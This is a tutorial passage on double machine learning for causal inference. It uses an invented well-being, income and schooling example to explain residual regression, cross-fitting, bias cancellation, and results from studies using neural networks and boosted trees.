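In version two, a person with income 1, schooling 1, hours 1.5 and noise of +1 has a well-being of 0.75. People with her schooling have an average income of 0.9, so her income residual is 0.1. The best prediction of her well-being without income is 1.8 − 2.25 = −0.45, so her well-being residual is 1.2, which is 2 × 0.1 plus the noise. The same equation holds for everybody, so the slope of the well-being residual on the income residual is 2.

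The standard error comes from the same formula as in linear regression. In version one, the income residuals have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 4, so the standard error is √(4 ÷ 1,000) = 0.063. In version two, schooling predicts most of income, so the variance of the residuals drops to 0.19 and the standard error rises to 0.145. The linear regression's standard errors were larger, at 0.08 and 0.18, because it left hours squared in the noise. Software for double machine learning uses a version of the formula that lets the variance of the noise differ from person to person, which matters for hours.

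If the networks learn the best possible predictions, the researcher gets these results:

| Variable | Coefficient | Standard error, version one | Standard error, version two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 0.063 | 0.145 |
| Schooling | 0 | 0.063 | 0.145 |
| Hours | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Schooling comes out as significant in about 5 of 100 samples, even in version two, which is as good a result as anyone could ask for. Several earlier methods went wrong when a network divided income's slope between income and schooling. That cannot happen here, because the variable under study is not an input to the network that predicts well-being.

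Income's coefficient and standard error also give its f², as in linear regression. The f² is 1.00 in version one and 0.19 in version two, the same as under the true function.

### Another estimand for hours

The coefficient for hours is zero, as in the linear regression, because the model fits a straight line for the variable under study and allows curves only for the other inputs. But the standard error of 0.12 is correct, unlike the one in the linear regression.

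The researcher can pick another estimand, such as the change in well-being when people go from average hours to one unit above, which is a drop of 1. Hardly anyone works exactly average hours, so in practice she would compare two groups, for example people within half a unit of the average and people between 0.5 and 1.5 units above it. The average slope would not help, since it is also zero for hours.

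For a comparison of two groups, double machine learning uses one network to predict the outcome in each group and another to predict the probability of being in a group, both from the other inputs. Each person then contributes

(prediction if working long hours − prediction if working average hours) ± (outcome − prediction) ÷ (probability of being in her own group)

with a plus for people who work long hours and a minus for the rest. The average over people is the effect, and the standard deviation of the contributions divided by the square root of their number is the standard error. With 1,000 cases of the invented data, about 625 people fall into the two groups. The effect is −0.84 with a standard error of 0.17, so the p-value is below 0.001. (It is not exactly −1 because the groups are bands.) A second comparison with people who work short hours would also give −0.84, and together the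 two rows describe the arch.

The researcher has to choose the groups before looking at the results, or the p-values will be too small. Choosing them also requires some idea of the shape, which a plot would supply in this case.

The coefficient also needs careful interpretation when an effect differs between people. According to *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (2024), it can still be interpreted as an average of causal effects with positive weights when the partially linear model is wrong, provided the data include all the confounders. A linear regression coefficient has this property only under strong linearity assumptions. But the weight on each group depends on the variance of the input's residuals as well as the group's share of the population. Suppose income has a slope of 3 in cities and 1 in the countryside, half the people live in each, and the income residuals have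 a variance of 1 in cities and 0.25 in the countryside. The coefficient is then (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.25) ÷ 1.25 = 2.6, although the average slope is 2.

### Why small errors nearly cancel

Real networks usually learn curves that are a little too flat. In version two, the best prediction of well-being without income contains 1.8 × schooling, and the best prediction of income is 0.9 × schooling. Suppose the networks have learned 1.5 and 0.8 instead, so the first is off by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. The coefficient of income then comes out as 2.05, because

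bias = error of income network × (error of well-being network − θ × error of income network) ÷ variance of the income residuals

which is 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ 0.20 = 0.05. That is a third of the standard error.

The formula multiplies errors by errors, so halving both networks' errors cuts the bias to about a quarter of its size, 0.013. If the income network is exactly right, mistakes in the well-being network cause no bias.

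A shortcut uses only one network. The researcher estimates g, subtracts it from well-being and regresses the remainder on income itself. If her estimate of g wrongly includes an extra 0.3 × schooling, the coefficient is 2 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.73. The bias of −0.27 is more than four times the shortcut's standard error of 0.063, and it only halves when the error in g halves. Chernozhukov and colleagues show the same contrast in a simulation with random forests. The shortcut's estimates were centered far from the true value, while those from double machine learning were centered on it and followed the normal curve.

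As in Shah and Peters' test, only the product of the two errors has to shrink faster than the standard error. This holds if each error meets the fourth-root condition of Williamson and colleagues. With 10,000 cases, the fourth root is 10, so two errors of 0.1 have a product of 0.01, which is one over the square root of 10,000. Under this condition, the researcher can compute the standard error as if she had known the best predictions.

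### Why the folds are necessary

The cancellation fails if the networks make predictions for their own training cases, because an overfitted network has partly memorized them. Suppose the well-being network has memorized 30 percent of each training person's deviation from the best prediction, and the income network has memorized nothing. On the training cases, the well-being residuals are then 30 percent too small, and the coefficient is 1.4 instead of 2. The well-being network has memorized nothing about the people in a held-out fold. Its predictions for them are noisier, but the noise is unrelated to their income.

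*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated treatment effect to test how much the combined formula and the held-out folds each contribute. With both, 94.5 percent of the 95 percent intervals contained the true effect. With the formula alone, 91.1 percent did. For estimators that used only one of the two predictions, the figure was between 81 and 85 percent, and the folds hardly helped.

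Folds can matter much more than this. In another of their simulations, with 1,000 cases and a true effect of zero, they used boosted trees to combine 200 instruments (variables that influence the outcome only through the variable under study). Without folds, the average estimate was 0.37 and none of the 1,000 intervals contained zero. With folds, the average was −0.02 and 95.9 percent of the intervals contained zero.

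The estimate also depends somewhat on how the data are randomly split. Ahrens and colleagues used random forests and data on 656 households to estimate how a hospital admission changes what American households pay for medical care. For one group of patients, five different splits gave effects between 3,204 and 3,486 dollars, a range equal to about 30 percent of the standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure with several splits, reporting the median estimate, and adding the spread between splits to the standard error.

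### How fast deep networks learn

For a long time nobody had shown that modern deep networks can meet the fourth-root condition. Farrell, Liang and Misra's *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference* (2018, journal version 2021) proved that they can. Their networks have many layers and use the zero-or-positive curve. Unlike Horel and Giesecke's theory, theirs doesn't limit the size of individual weights.

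They consider a network that grows in width and depth with the sample at a set rate. With high probability, its average squared distance from the true function is at most

constant × n^(−β ÷ (β + d)) × (ln n)⁸

plus a much smaller term. Here d is the number of continuous inputs, and β measures smoothness, roughly how many times one can differentiate the true function and still get something bounded. Taking the square root gives the typical error, which shrinks faster than one over the fourth root of n whenever β is greater than d. With two continuous inputs and β = 3, for example, the typical error shrinks like n to the power −0.3, apart from the logarithms, and −0.25 would be the limit. So the bias from the two networks becomes negligible next to the standard error, and the usual p-values and confidence intervals are valid in large samples.

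Farrell and colleagues prove this without held-out folds. They argue that networks need a lot of data and that splitting the sample may do more harm than good.

The smoothness condition is demanding for survey data. With ten continuous inputs, the true functions would need to be smooth to the eleventh derivative, which nobody can check. (Inputs with only a few categories do not count toward d.) The bound also gives no guarantee at ordinary sample sizes, because with 1,000 cases the logarithmic factor alone is about five million. In addition, the theorem applies to the network of a given size that fits the training data best, but actual training often ends with a different one. The theorem is a good reason to think that the approach is sound in principle, but a researcher with 1,000 cases has to rely on simulations and on checks in her own data.

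### Catalogs for 195,821 customers

Farrell, Liang and Misra applied their result to an experiment by a large American retailer. The firm mailed a catalog to 195,821 randomly chosen customers out of 292,657. The outcome is what each customer spent over the next three months, and the networks had about 150 inputs, such as demographics and past purchases. Only 6.2 percent of the customers bought anything. Average spending was 8.16 dollars with a catalog and 5.60 without, a difference of 2.56.

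They trained eight networks with one to three hidden layers and between 4,622 and 17,992 weights. The estimated effect of a catalog ranged from 2.37 to 2.61 dollars, and every confidence interval extended about 0.33 dollars to either side of the estimate. The design of the network hardly affected the estimate. As a check, they used only customers who had received no catalog and randomly labeled half of them as treated. The estimated effect was −0.024 dollars.

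But the experiment is an easy case because random assignment already makes the two groups alike, which leaves no influence of other inputs for the networks to remove. The plain difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.17, and its interval (2.24 to 2.89) is as narrow as those of the networks. Deep networks with 150 inputs therefore did not improve on this simple estimate of the average effect. The networks were more useful for deciding whom to mail. With the first network, expected profit per customer was 2.02 dollars if the firm mailed nobody, 2.23 if it mailed everybody and 2.37 if it mailed only people who had bought something in the previous calendar year.

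Their simulations include the harder case in which the other inputs influence who gets the treatment. With 10,000 cases and 20 inputs, between 93 and 96 percent of the 95 percent intervals contained the true effect. With 100 inputs and curved relationships, the figure was sometimes as low as 90 percent, and it was lowest for networks with four layers of 80 units. Methods for preventing overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, often increased the bias and widened the intervals, but researchers with small samples usually need some method of this kind.

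### A network with a linear part

It may seem simpler to build the coefficient into the network:

prediction = b × income + network(hours, schooling)

Training then adjusts b together with all the weights, and b looks like a regression coefficient. Farrell and colleagues' network for the catalogs is more flexible because its coefficient can differ from customer to customer. It has two outputs for each customer, the spending without a catalog and the extra spending with one, and the prediction is the first plus the second times a yes-or-no indicator for the catalog.

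The coefficient b has the same weakness as the one-network shortcut. In version two, the model can still attribute part of income's slope to schooling, so stopping training early can leave b far from 2. Training also doesn't give a standard error for b.

Farrell, Liang and Misra describe a way to get one. The researcher trains a network on one sample and uses its output as a new feature. In a second, independent sample, she runs an ordinary regression of the outcome on income and this feature. The usual standard errors apply, but the coefficient is the influence of income with the *learned* feature held fixed. If the network has learned −hours² + 0.3 × schooling, the regression gives income a coefficient of 1.73, the same error as before.

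In this example, she can easily fix the problem by also including schooling itself in the regression, which returns income's coefficient to 2. Schooling's coefficient is −0.3, but it only offsets the network's mistake and is not evidence of schooling's effect. This works because income depends linearly on schooling. Otherwise she needs a network for income as well, which is double machine learning again.

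*A Primer on Deep Learning for Causal Inference* (Koch, Sainburg and colleagues, 2025, *Sociological Methods & Research*) introduces social scientists to networks that predict both the outcome and the treatment. One of them, Dragonnet, uses shared layers to predict the outcome with a treatment, the outcome without it, and the probability of receiving it. An extra term in the training objective contains one adjustable number that shifts the outcome predictions to improve the estimate of the average effect. The standard error is calculated from the spread of each person's contribution to that estimate, as in the comparison of long and average hours.

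### When the coefficient is a cause

The procedure requires no causal assumptions, and the slope of one set of residuals on the other is an adjusted association, meaning the difference in well-being between people who differ in income but have the same other inputs. Chernozhukov and colleagues call the coefficient a treatment effect only if the variable is as good as random once the other inputs are fixed.

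For income, this requires that the data contain everything that influences both income and well-being. Suppose they lack health, which has a correlation of 0.5 with income and raises well-being by 1 per unit. In version one the coefficient becomes 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.07. A larger survey or a better network would reduce the standard error but not the bias. Well-being must also not influence income. The R package *DoubleML* (2021) includes a diagram of these assumptions, in which the only arrow between the variable under study and the outcome points toward the outcome.

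People with the same values of the other inputs must also differ in the variable. If income and schooling had a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of income's coefficient would be 0.45. The resulting wide confidence interval makes this problem visible, unlike a missing confounder, which leaves the interval narrow.

Even the list of other inputs depends on the causal question. In version two, suppose schooling raises income and income raises well-being. The coefficient of schooling is 0 when income is among the other inputs and 1.8, with a standard error of 0.07, when it is not. Both are correct, because one more unit of schooling raises well-being by 1.8, all of it through income. A researcher who wants the total effect of schooling has to leave income out, and she can't learn this from any measure of predictive accuracy.

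Inputs that are right for adjusting one variable may be wrong for another, which is also a reason not to fill a whole regression table by running the procedure once per row.

### Uses and results at ordinary sample sizes

Koch and colleagues write that deep learning "remains conspicuously underutilized by social scientists", for causal questions and in general. They see the most promise where the inputs to adjust for are things such as images or text, rather than columns of numbers. For example, snap judgments of a politician's competence from a photograph predict electoral success. But older faces look more competent, and older politicians are more often incumbents. Even without recorded ages, a network could learn to adjust for age from the picture. They also cite a study that uses a network to adjust for a paper's text when estimating whether equations help it get into computer science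 conferences. Sociologists have begun to combine networks with DAGs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects, as in *Deep Learning with DAGs* (Balgi, Daoud and colleagues, 2025).

For ordinary survey tables the evidence is less encouraging. Ahrens and colleagues reanalyzed 258,352 jobs posted on Amazon's online labor market to see whether better-paid jobs fill faster. The outcome is the logarithm of the time until a job is filled, the variable under study is the logarithm of the pay, and the other inputs include the text of the job description, which a language model turned into numbers. They tried 12 prediction methods:

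| Method | R² for time, held-out cases | R² for pay, held-out cases | Coefficient of pay (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.01 (1.87) |
| Neural network 2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | −3.93 (3.11) |
| Neural network 3 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 2.08 (3.23) |
| Boosted trees 1 | 0.85 | 0.74 | −0.049 (0.034) |
| Boosted trees 2 | 0.86 | 0.75 | −0.040 (0.022) |
| Boosted trees 3 | 0.86 | 0.75 | −0.061 (0.022) |

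With the boosted trees, 10 percent higher pay is associated with a job filling about half a percent sooner. The networks produce no usable estimate, even with a quarter of a million cases. A different design might have done better, since the networks barely predicted the outcome. But the theory covers networks that learn fast enough, and it gives a researcher no way to tell whether hers does.

Small samples make this worse. *Double Machine Learning with High-dimensional Interactive Fixed Effects* (2026) simulated panel data, which are repeated observations of the same units, and found that networks were the least stable of the methods it compared. A few extreme estimates drove their results, and their standard errors were far too small. The networks had trouble with functions that jump, especially with only 20 units and at least as many inputs. More units improved their average performance,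 but boosted trees and the lasso always had less bias.

The method accepts any good predictor, so researchers do not have to use a network. Ahrens and colleagues advise trying several, including a linear regression, and reporting how well each one predicts held-out cases, which takes no extra fitting because the data are already split into folds. A weighted average of the predictors is often a good choice. For the online jobs, the average put nearly all its weight on the boosted trees and gave a coefficient of −0.054 with a standard error of 0.020. Ahrens and colleagues would treat it as a warning if methods that predict well disagreed about the coefficient. In a survey of 1,000 people, the comparison takes only a few minutes of computing.
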